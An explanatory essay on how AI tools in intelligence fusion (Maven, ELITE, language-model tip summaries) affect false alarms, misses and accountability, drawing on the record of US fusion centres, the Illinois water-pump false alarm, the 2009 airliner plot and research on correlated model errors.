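# How AI-assisted intelligence fusion changes analytic error and accountability

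## What is intelligence fusion, and what does AI do in it?

Intelligence fusion is the combining of information from several sources or agencies into one assessment. The sources can be satellite photographs, intercepted calls, police files, tips from the public or spies' reports. The assessment is usually a short document on which somebody else will act. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot watch a missile site or sit in on a foreign cabinet themselves. Fusion adds another handover, since the people who combine the information mostly did not gather it. Software now does part of the combining. An AI fusion system uses AI to match, rank or summarise information from several sources, or to draw conclusions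 from it.

In the United States, the word also refers to the work of fusion centres, offices that spread because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, the CIA had information about al-Qaida's intentions and the FBI knew of its activities inside the country, including pilot training, but nobody put the two together, according to *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications and intelligence. Some state police bureaus had already been doing a form of fusion work. By January 2008, 9/11 had led to the formal establishment of more than 40 state, local and regional centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* (2008). The case for them was that more streams of information give a more accurate picture of risk. The Congressional Research Service's *A Summary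 of Fusion Centers* treats this as a presumption, along with the idea that local police are unusually well placed to notice things. Much of the argument about false alarms depends on whether more streams of information do improve accuracy.

Congress defined fusion centres in law in August 2007. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, a fusion centre is a joint effort in which at least two federal, state, local or tribal agencies combine resources, expertise or information to better "detect, prevent, investigate, apprehend, and respond to criminal or terrorist activity". The definition covers ordinary crime and does not specify a method. States and localities create and run the centres. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supports them and posts its own analysts there, whose first duty is to help local agencies develop a "comprehensive and accurate threat picture". Task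 forces led by the FBI handle terrorism investigations, according to *Fusion Centers* in the magazine Police Chief. So a centre's report normally goes to someone outside the centre, who decides what to do about it.

### One report, from a phone call to a search

According to the West Virginia Fusion Center, information is collected, integrated, evaluated, analysed and then disseminated. An invented case illustrates these steps.

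A guard at a city reservoir sees a man photographing the pumping station from a rented van and phones the police. A patrol officer takes the guard's account, gets the driver's name, Paul Weber, from the rental company, and files a report with the state's fusion centre. This step is called collection, and the guard and the officer have already shaped what the centre will know. The guard said the man "kept looking at the fence", which the officer wrote up as "appeared to survey security measures".

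The next step is matching, in which a clerk or software at the centre searches for the name across police files, licence records and reports from businesses. The search returns an old traffic fine and a chemical supplier's note about an unusually large order of chlorine. The fine is the photographer's, but the chlorine went to a different Paul Weber, who looks after swimming pools two counties away.

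An analyst then has to decide what the joined facts mean, a step called inference. Photographs, a fence and chlorine suggest an attack on the water supply. The analyst may then fall into confirmation bias, which is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The analyst looks for foreign travel, finds a two-week trip to Egypt and counts it as evidence. Weber is writing a thesis on pumps, as a secretary at the university would have explained, but nobody calls to ask.

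The analyst writes up the judgement in a page and a half. The analyst's notes include one line of doubt about whether both records concern the same man, but the draft leaves it out. A supervisor reviews the draft for clarity, sourcing and privacy rules without reopening the records, and sends it to the city police. A detective uses it to obtain a warrant and searches Weber's flat.

The detective finds lenses and lecture notes, so the report was a false alarm, a warning or accusation where there is no threat. Suppose also that a dismissed technician had written to the water company, threatening to wreck the same pumps, and that the letter stayed in a personnel file. That would be a miss, a real threat that nobody reported or recognised. One inquiry can easily produce both errors, because the hours the analyst spent on Weber were not available for the technician.

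Weber may now want to know who is accountable for the search. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. The candidates here are the guard, the officer, the firm that sold the matching software, the analyst, the supervisor and the detective, and all but the guard can point to an earlier step.

In practice, the work is less orderly than this. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional cycle with one in which collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time. For Weber, that could mean police reading about the chlorine while the centre was still finding out whose it was.

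### Three kinds of AI in the chain

Some models label an image, a recording or a radio signal as, for example, a truck, a launcher or a gunshot. Such a model might watch the reservoir's cameras and flag the van. The best-known military system that uses these models is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data company, supplies to the Pentagon. It combines computer vision with machine learning and data integration to identify targets, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?*. It therefore does the first sorting of sensor data and much of the matching, then delivers the result to a commander, who still makes the decision. By their account, before 2026, twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US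 Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's AI chief credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures don't show how many of the 13,000 targets the military had identified correctly.

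Other software matches records and links people, addresses or objects. At this step, one Paul Weber can be wrongly linked to the other's chlorine. One example is ELITE, another Palantir product, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it may deport. In its public list of AI uses, under *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS presents the tool as a remedy for address information that is hard to read in rap sheets and warrants. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, also describes a map of potential targets, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. ELITE thus does the matching and gives officers something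 close to a finished lead. A high score for an address is not evidence about why the person is on the map. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* raises a related legal concern, that a probability about where someone lives is hard to reconcile with the rules on warrants and probable cause.

Language models, which answer questions and draft text, are the most recent addition to this work. ICE runs one on its tip line. In *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, DHS reports that the model adds a short summary to each tip submitted online, so that analysts get the gist before the details, and helps the team identify urgent cases faster. This help is mostly clerical, but the model also does part of the inference before an analyst reads the tip, because its summary gives the analyst a first impression and its sorting determines which tips people read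 while they still matter.

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency also plans to give employees AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with its standards, which would put a language model into both the writing and the review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the earlier report was written with no human involvement, a stronger claim than Defense One's. The two accounts differ on whether a person judged the draft before it went out, which matters most for accountability.

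The three kinds overlap in practice. ELITE uses generative AI to read documents before it builds leads from them, and Maven does far more than label pictures. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) makes a distinction that is probably more useful to anyone who has to check an output. It separates AI-facilitated outputs, which an analyst could produce by hand but more slowly, from AI-generated ones, which an analyst working alone could not have produced. An analyst can check with a few phone calls whether the two Webers are the same man. If a model rated Weber's movements as similar to those of past attackers, based on patterns across millions of records, the analyst could not check the rating that way and would need to know how often such ratings had been right.

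### Why the chain can err more, or less, than its parts

Suppose that matching goes wrong in 5 cases out of 100, inference in 5 and writing in 5, that these faults are independent, and that any one of them spoils the report. Then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of the reports are sound and 14 in 100 are faulty, though every step is 95 per cent accurate. Now add a reviewer who goes back to the records and stops two faulty reports in three. Fewer than 5 in 100 are then both faulty and released, so the chain does slightly better than any of those three steps alone. If the reviewer reads only the finished page and stops one faulty report in ten, nearly 13 in 100 get through. The same three steps give very different chains, depending on what the reviewer looks at. (A reviewer who also stops sound reports will turn some of them into misses.)

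The faults are also rarely independent. Weber's analyst reasoned fairly well from a false match. The analyst would have shown good judgement in a test on clean records, but the report would still have been wrong. The accuracy of a component, which developers usually measure, is therefore a weak guide to the accuracy of the final assessment.

Doubts also tend to get lost as a report is passed along. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". It suggests AI could help, since software could record every step with little effort and leave an auditable log behind the report. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also from *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass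 errors on to colleagues. Both arguments come from people close to the work, but neither is backed by measurements. Both could be right, because analysts may still trust an AI-written assessment too much if they never check the log.

Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day and got a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and the topic was harmless. Still, a supervisor who reruns an analyst's query to check it may not see the answer the analyst saw.

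The number of systems an organisation relies on affects how easily its users can spot errors. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Users of a single system have much less to reconcile, but a fault in it reaches all of them at once, and they have fewer other systems to compare it with. NATO may face the reverse problem. David Cattler, formerly its intelligence chief, asked in the AFCEA article what happens when 32 allies run different models on much the same data and reach different conclusions. Such disagreement would be slow and awkward to deal with, but it would reveal an error that the allies might miss if they all shared one answer.

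### What is public, and what secrecy does to the evidence

The statute is public, and so are the lists of AI uses that a White House budget office memorandum requires of federal agencies. DHS released its 2025 list in January 2026, and law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop noted that Palantir appeared on the list for the first time, although people had long assumed that it was a familiar DHS supplier. The entries for ELITE and the tip line each describe a problem and the expected benefits, which are forecasts by the office that wanted the tool.

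What the public knows about Maven and the CIA's tools comes largely from officials' speeches, which focus on speed and scale. Failures become public in other ways, as when unnamed sources told CNN about a false report, prepared with AI, that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Neither the speeches nor accounts like this one provide an error rate. Outsiders can't tell whether that report was one bad product among a hundred or among a million, and misses leave even less trace than false alarms.

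Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, told AFCEA that the intelligence agencies are not yet willing to share all their raw information, because they must protect sources and because the CIA should not normally see some of the FBI's material on Americans. So the software can match only what the agencies release to it, and even inside government, few people can follow one report through the whole chain and score the result.

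No public trial has measured a deployed AI fusion system against ground truth, so researchers use substitutes. Kahn and colleagues, who describe the existing evidence on how militaries use AI as limited, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a hypothetical target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Researchers can count errors exactly in such an experiment because they know the right answer, but the cadets face no real target, classified files or waiting commander. Field cases have those conditions but no error count. For now, any figure for how often a system like Maven or ELITE misleads its users is extrapolated from experiments to the field.

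## How well did the post-9/11 fusion centres perform?

The US state and local fusion centres have the longest public record of any fusion effort, and Congress has investigated them several times. People did nearly all the matching, inference and writing in the years investigated, so the record gives a rough idea of how fusion fails without AI. It is a poor baseline for accuracy, because investigators mostly asked whether reports were useful to their readers and rarely checked whether they were true.

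### The 2012 Senate investigation

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, the result of two years' work by staff of both parties. The staff concentrated on the short draft reports that DHS officers posted at the centres wrote from information local police had collected. The officers sent these drafts to Washington, where reviewers either published them to other agencies or cancelled them. The staff counted 610 drafts from the period 1 April 2009 to 30 April 2010.

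Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security cancelled 188 of the fusion centres' draft reports, about 31 per cent. Some contained nothing useful, some broke the department's rules on privacy and civil liberties, and some were unrelated to its tasks. Reviewers cancelled drafts about terrorism most often, at over 45 per cent, although terrorism was the main reason the centres received federal money.

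According to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, one draft concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, because some of the listed writers had entries in a federal database of known or suspected terrorists. A reviewer objected that the First Amendment protects such writing unless something in it points to violence or another crime. Other drafts concerned American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. Another described two men in a fishing boat on the Mexican border who had avoided eye contact with wildlife officers and whose boat sat low in the water. The reviewer thought this might mean something but fell well short of what the department should report. Like the invented case of Paul Weber at the reservoir, these drafts started from ordinary behaviour, and the book list became alarming only once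 somebody matched it against a second source.

The reviewers published the other 422 drafts, 386 of them as unclassified reports. Only 94 of those 386 had any connection with terrorism. Most of the 94 came out months after the centre had received the information, more than a quarter seemed to duplicate what the FBI was already sharing through a faster channel, and one repeated material from a Justice Department press release. The subcommittee could not identify any report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. Its summary called the reporting "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely". FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) said more mildly that hundreds of millions of dollars had produced few real results.

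The 188 cancellations are evidence of poor drafting, but also of a review that worked to some extent, because reviewers caught those drafts before they reached readers who might act on them. Nobody knows what share of the bad drafts the reviewers stopped, because the subcommittee did not check the published reports against later events. The higher cancellation rate for terrorism drafts also has more than one possible explanation. Terrorists are very rare among the people police notice, which would make these drafts harder to get right even for a good analyst, and reviewers may have held them to a stricter standard because a mistake could do more harm.

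The finding that no report uncovered a threat is stronger, since DHS had every reason to refute it and needed only one clear counter-example to do so. But what it shows about the centres' performance depends on how many threats there were to find. If local police came across no terrorist plot in those 13 months, even perfect centres would have uncovered none. The subcommittee had no way to count the plots that the centres could have found but missed.

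The Senate subcommittee also examined only part of the centres' work. The 610 drafts it reviewed were those sent to Washington. Centres also send bulletins to their own police forces, answer detectives' questions, look up number plates and help to track gangs, and some pass information between emergency services during floods or storms. The subcommittee did not measure whether any of this solved crimes or helped in disasters. A sheriff who got a suspect's address from a centre within ten minutes would have had good reason to value it, but the Senate's figures would not include that.

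### A burnt-out pump and a login from Russia

Eighteen months after the subcommittee's sample ended, a centre in Illinois produced the best-documented false alarm in the record. Several people later explained publicly what they had done, so the error can be traced almost step by step.

Jim Mimlitz owned a small company that had helped set up the control system of the Curran-Gardner water district, outside Springfield. This type of system, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), lets operators monitor and switch machinery from a computer. In June 2011, while Mimlitz was on a family holiday in Russia, someone from the district called his mobile and asked him to look at some stored data. He logged in with his own username, read the charts and gave his advice. By his own account in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011), he did not mention where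 he was. He also logged in from Germany during a stopover.

On 8 November a pump at the district failed. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address in June, with Mimlitz's username beside it. The district reported this to an environmental regulator, out of what a trustee called "an abundance of caution". Zetter names the Environmental Protection Agency, while Associated Press (2011) mentions only a state agency. From there the information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, the state's fusion centre.

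Two days after the pump failed, the centre issued a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to the note, an intruder at a Russian IP address had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out. The centre assumed that somebody had stolen Mimlitz's credentials, and nobody there called him, although his name was in the log. The centre also reported that operators had noticed "glitches" in the remote access system for two or three months, which made the intrusion look like a long campaign.

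The note went to a mailing list of emergency managers and others, and a copy reached Joe Weiss, a security consultant. Weiss wrote about it on his blog and read parts of it to a journalist at KrebsOnSecurity (2011), which published them with a DHS statement that there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure. By then newspapers were describing the first destruction of American infrastructure by a hacker. The Senate subcommittee found, however, that DHS's own intelligence office had stated the attack as fact in a daily briefing for Congress and the intelligence agencies.

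ICS-CERT, the department's team of specialists in industrial control systems, first heard of the note on 16 November, six days after it came out. The team asked the centre for its evidence and received a log file, but could not confirm an intrusion from it. Team members then went to the plant with the FBI to inspect the equipment and interview staff. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, reported no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia. The team was still analysing why the pump had failed. Mimlitz, who had recognised himself in the news stories and checked his phone records, told Zetter that the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault and contained no sign that anyone had switched the system on and off.

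The Illinois centre's raw facts were correct. The address was Russian, the username was Mimlitz's, and the pump had failed. The centre went wrong by drawing two false inferences from these facts, whereas in the invented Weber case a clerk or a program joined the records of two men.

The centre inferred from a Russian IP address and an American's username that a thief had used the username. It assumed that Mimlitz would never have been in Russia, but the log would have looked the same if he had logged in from there himself. The German login might have helped, because the same username appearing in Frankfurt on the way to Russia fits a family holiday better than a theft. A telephone call to Mimlitz would have settled the matter.

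The other inference was that the login had caused the pump to fail. The two events were five months apart, and their only connection was that the repairman found the login while investigating the pump. Pumps burn out for many ordinary reasons. Blaming the login also required the claim that the intruder had switched the system on and off, and investigators found nothing in the logs to support it. Zetter could not establish whether the repairman or the centre first jumped to the conclusion of a hack. Once the centre believed there had been one, though, the glitches looked like further evidence. Mimlitz attributed them to an old computer and a botched network change by another contractor about a year earlier.

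This is a fairly clear case of confirmation bias, but more data could also have helped. Airlines send DHS their passenger lists for international flights, so the department probably held a record of Mimlitz's journey. An analyst who saw that record beside the log would have had good reason to doubt the theft. Software that only linked the username to the address would have made the same mistake faster.

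The defence of the centre is that its note was a first alert. The Associated Press described the reports as raw information that the centre did not mean as conclusive, and a state has reason to report a possible attack on its water supply before it has proof. But the note's title stated that an intrusion had occurred, and Weiss complained to Zetter that nobody had marked the note as preliminary. The omission matters because the federal briefing had no caveat to remove. The Illinois State Police and DHS each attributed the report to the other, and the police spokeswoman said that the centre's review was about the leak.

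The leak is also why anyone outside knows of the error. ICS-CERT wrote that it would not normally name the parties to an incident, and did so here because unconfirmed information was already public. If Weiss had not received a copy, the correction might have gone only to the few offices that asked for it. The Illinois case therefore shows clearly how such an error arises, but it is little evidence of how often. There may have been dozens like it, or this may have been the only one.

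### Zazi, Shahzad and the problem of credit

DHS had success stories of its own, and the subcommittee checked some of them. Two concerned famous plots.

Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. DHS credited the state's fusion centre with helping in the case. The centre did help, but the FBI was already following Zazi because surveillance abroad had picked up his email to an address in Pakistan that intelligence agencies connected with al-Qaida. Colorado's officers and analysts supported an existing federal investigation. The state police could have given the same support from their ordinary offices.

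Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square on 1 May 2010. It failed to explode, and street vendors noticed the smoke. Investigators traced him through the vehicle's identification number and the person who had sold it, and agents arrested him two days later aboard an aircraft at Kennedy airport. DHS pointed to fusion centres in New York and Florida that had passed on information about him, but they did so only after he had left the bomb in the square. No one, including the fusion centres, had warned of the attack.

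The disagreement over these cases is partly about what should count as success. If a centre deserves credit whenever its staff made an investigation easier, both are successes. But Congress had paid to test whether pooling local and federal information would reveal threats that the separate agencies would overlook, and in both cases it seems much the same thing would have happened without the centre. Helping the FBI with a known suspect is useful work, but it isn't evidence that fusion detects unknown suspects.

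### The replies

Shortly after the Senate subcommittee's report came out, its parent, the full Homeland Security Committee, denounced it and credited fusion centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), who wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union and sided with the subcommittee. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the subcommittee had looked for reports that uncovered or disrupted a plot, while "a significant role" can include help like Colorado's with Zazi.

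According to Security Magazine, which cites a Fox News story, DHS called the report outdated, inaccurate and too focused on the information the programme produced, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The complaint about age has some merit, since the drafts were two and a half years old when the report came out and the department could have improved its training and review in that time. However, the Illinois note and the briefing that repeated it date from well after the sample. The complaint about scope is fair as far as it goes, but the department answered with examples and gave no count of its own. Its estimates of federal spending on the centres ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

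In July 2013 the Republican majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee published a study of the network. The committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013) presents it as a comprehensive study of centres across the country and describes the network as a way to close the gaps in information sharing that 9/11 had exposed. A later review by the same committee's staff, in the Congress that began in 2017, calls the centres the "connection point" between front-line police and the national intelligence agencies. Both reviews explain well what the centres are for and what money, staff and access to data they need, but they are much weaker as evidence of results. A centre can connect police with intelligence agencies and still pass on a false report, as the Illinois note showed.

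In 2010, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office argued that DHS needed standard measures of the centres' results and added value if the centres were to keep receiving federal support. DHS agreed. According to DHS, it first collected five performance measures in its 2012 assessment and did so again in 2013. The same yearly assessment scored each centre on its capabilities, such as whether it had approved plans for receiving, analysing and passing on information and staff trained to follow them. By 2013 the average score was above 90 out of 100.

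A centre could earn a high mark of this kind even after issuing the pump note. A written procedure for analysis is probably better than none, but the score does not change when a warning turns out to be wrong. The performance measures came closer to measuring results. One, for example, counted the reports of suspicious activity that led the FBI to open an investigation or add to one. That count at least depends on a judgement by somebody outside the centre, but it is still a weak test of accuracy, since the FBI would have been right to look into the Illinois pump and would have found nothing there.

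Academic researchers have also found it hard to judge the centres' performance. Priscilla Regan and Torin Monahan, who interviewed staff at centres around the country, described how offices founded for counterterrorism moved towards ordinary crime and general hazards, partly because most states had so little terrorism to analyse. Other scholars have surveyed centre staff and the police who receive their products. These surveys can show whether officers read the bulletins and find them relevant, but they are a doubtful guide to accuracy because an officer who receives a warning seldom learns whether the threat was real. Officers may well rate a vivid false alarm above a cautious report in which analysts say the evidence is thin.

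### The airliner of Christmas Day 2009

The attempt to bomb Northwest Airlines Flight 253 is the strongest argument against having agencies join less information, even though the errors so far have mostly been false alarms. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear as the aircraft approached Detroit from Amsterdam. The device burned without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

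This failure belonged to the federal agencies, above all the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and not to the state fusion centres. The government had created the National Counterterrorism Center after 9/11 to combine intelligence for the whole country. In November, Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria and warned officials that his son had come under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. Separately, intelligence agencies had intercepted members of al-Qaida's branch in Yemen talking about using a Nigerian in an attack, and they had fragments of a name.

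The embassy sent the father's warning to Washington. Someone misspelled the surname, so the State Department at first believed that the young man had no valid American visa, though he did. The National Counterterrorism Center added him to its large database of known or suspected terrorists, but nobody thought the father's warning was enough on its own to put him on the much shorter list that would have kept him off the aircraft. No analyst considered the warning together with the intercepts from Yemen.

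A White House review in January 2010 concluded that the government had had enough information to disrupt the plot to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but had mainly failed to connect and understand it. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points at which agencies had failed. Some of the failures were technical. For example, an FBI analyst's computer was set up in a way that kept relevant reports from appearing. Nearly all the relevant information was available to somebody who had the right access and knew what to look for.

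Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. The reviewers knew which name to search for, whereas analysts in December had thousands of fragments and no reason to single out these. Details such as a worried father, Nigerian nationality or a trip to Yemen would each have matched many people who meant no harm. Even so, the case is good evidence that joining records can be valuable. Software is also well suited to part of the task, since a program that tolerates spelling mistakes would very probably have found the visa.

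The Illinois centre wrongly linked a real login to a real breakdown, while in 2009 the agencies failed to link facts that pointed to a real plot. Reducing either kind of error tends to increase the other. After the Christmas attempt, the government loosened the criteria for its no-fly list, and by early 2012 the list had about 21,000 names, roughly twice as many as a year before. The longer list presumably included more dangerous people and also more innocent people like Mimlitz.

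### What anyone has measured since 2022

The same trade-off appeared in the inquiries into the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In March 2022 the inspector general of DHS found that the department's intelligence office identified threats before the attack but issued no intelligence product about them in time. Some staff said they had become hesitant to report information after criticism of their reporting on the 2020 protests in Portland. *Planned in Plain Sight*, a June 2023 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, reached a similar conclusion about the FBI and DHS.

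The fusion centre in Washington, D.C., did better. Its head of intelligence, Donell Harvin, had noticed that violent groups which did not normally cooperate were organising together online, and he arranged a call with other centres around the country days before the attack. This is probably the best recent example of a centre doing what Congress had hoped for, because local analysts connected scattered signs and reached the right conclusion before the event. It also shows that a correct assessment is not enough, since the police at the Capitol were still unprepared.

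Most evaluations in these years dealt with oversight, privacy and management. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that has long criticised the centres, argued in December 2022 that they had a record of flawed reporting and little supervision. In August 2023 Congress's auditors told the DHS intelligence office, which posts federal analysts at the centres, to improve its privacy oversight and its measures of its own effectiveness. The first recommendation on such measures had come thirteen years earlier. In 2025 DHS planned to cut about three quarters of that office's staff, then put the plan on hold when police associations objected. Their objection is some evidence that local forces value the service, but it does not show how often its analysis is right.

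Unlike the reported attack on the Illinois pump, the cyberattacks on Minnesota utilities in July 2026 were real. Hackers disrupted dozens of water and wastewater utilities, and the state's fusion centre issued an alert about malicious cyber activity while the attacks were going on. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reports that WaterISAC, an industry group for water utilities, cited the alert in a memo to its members that linked the attacks to Iran. A centre with a strict rule against passing on unconfirmed reports might have said nothing, and other utilities would have had less time to protect themselves.

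Between them, the centre's alert and the WaterISAC memo made two claims that could be checked, that hackers were attacking the utilities and that the attacks came from Iran. The first could be true even if the second was false. The centres' published measures count products, procedures, investigations opened and satisfied readers, but do not record whether the claims in an alert later held up. Checking need not take long. In Illinois, ICS-CERT published a refutation seven days after first hearing of the note, using a log file, a visit to the plant and a conversation with the man whose name was in the log.

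## Why does joining more data produce false alarms, and when can AI reduce them?

Even a detector that is nearly always right will raise mostly false alarms if the threat's base rate, its share of all the cases examined, is low enough. This matters for fusion because joining records usually means examining more people.

Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are plotting an attack, and an agency joins its records and runs a detector over everybody. The detector flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so it flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Although the detector is wrong about just one person in a hundred, only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter.

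A better detector that still finds 99 plotters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one flagged person in a hundred is a plotter. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

An agency can also cut false alarms without a better detector, but it will miss more plotters. Most detectors give each person a score and issue an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The table shows how raising that threshold changes the original detector's results. It assumes that innocent people's scores and plotters' scores follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to produce the 99 per cent and 1 per cent rates above.

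| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Plotters found | Plotters missed | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 590,000 | nearly all 100 | fewer than 1 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 94 | 6 | 1 in 107 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 82 | 18 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 65 | 35 | 2 in 5 |

No row in the table is the correct one, because choosing between them means deciding how many innocent people the police may trouble for each plotter they catch. That is a policy question, even when an engineer sets the number. When the US government loosened the criteria for its no-fly list after the failed Christmas bombing of 2009, it in effect moved to a higher row.

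Defenders of large-scale matching reasonably point out that agencies rarely scan a whole population, and that a narrower search raises far fewer false alarms. If officers first narrow the search to 10,000 people who had contact with a known cell, and all 100 plotters are among them, the same detector finds 99 plotters and raises 99 false alarms. But this narrowing depends on already knowing about the cell, and Congress funded fusion largely to find people nobody knew about.

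The other reply is that a false alarm may do little harm. If an analyst can clear a flagged person in ten minutes by looking at a few more records, 100,000 false alarms would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for nine analysts. Most governments would accept that workload to find 99 plotters, but they would not search 100,000 flats. So the harm depends mostly on what follows an alert, and on whether the ten-minute check can tell a plotter from someone studying pumps.

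### What a second check removes

Suppose the agency sends every flagged person to a checker, human or software, with the same error rates as the detector. If the checker's errors are independent of the detector's, it wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the 100,000 false alarms, or about 1,000. It also confirms 98 of the 99 plotters, so about one in eleven of the remaining alerts is real. If the checker errs on exactly the same people as the detector, it removes no false alarms. The agency is then worse off, because each of the 100,000 false alarms now comes with a confirmation.

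Real checkers fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relation, which follows from the definition of correlation. If two checks have false-alarm rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of harmless cases that both wrongly flag is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both checks would raise a false alarm if their errors were independent, and the rest comes from the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) language models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their verdicts on whether statements were true. If both checks have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, that correlation would leave about 26,000 of the 100,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 if the checks were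 independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 would leave about 6,000.

The correlation matters much more here than it did in their experiment. Their models wrongly accepted false statements roughly one time in five for the better readings, and at that rate chance accounted for about half of the shared errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent, chance accounts for almost none of them. The figure of 26,000 is an illustration, because a correlation measured on a true-or-false test may not hold for a detector of plotters. But it follows from the algebra that, if the correlation stays the same, more accurate checks owe a larger share of their shared errors to it.

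### How far AI models err together

An organisation that wants a second opinion from AI will probably ask another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different that opinion is likely to be, using the recorded answers of more than 350 language models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on another. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 and 13 per cent respectively. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size.

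*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger panel. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the main set of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. Nine independent judges should do far better together than any one of them alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

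Kohli expressed this as a number of effective votes, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models as judges, with a correlation of 0.39, gave about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6. Human annotators did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so unanimity was not near-proof and the shared answer was wrong in about one case in eleven.

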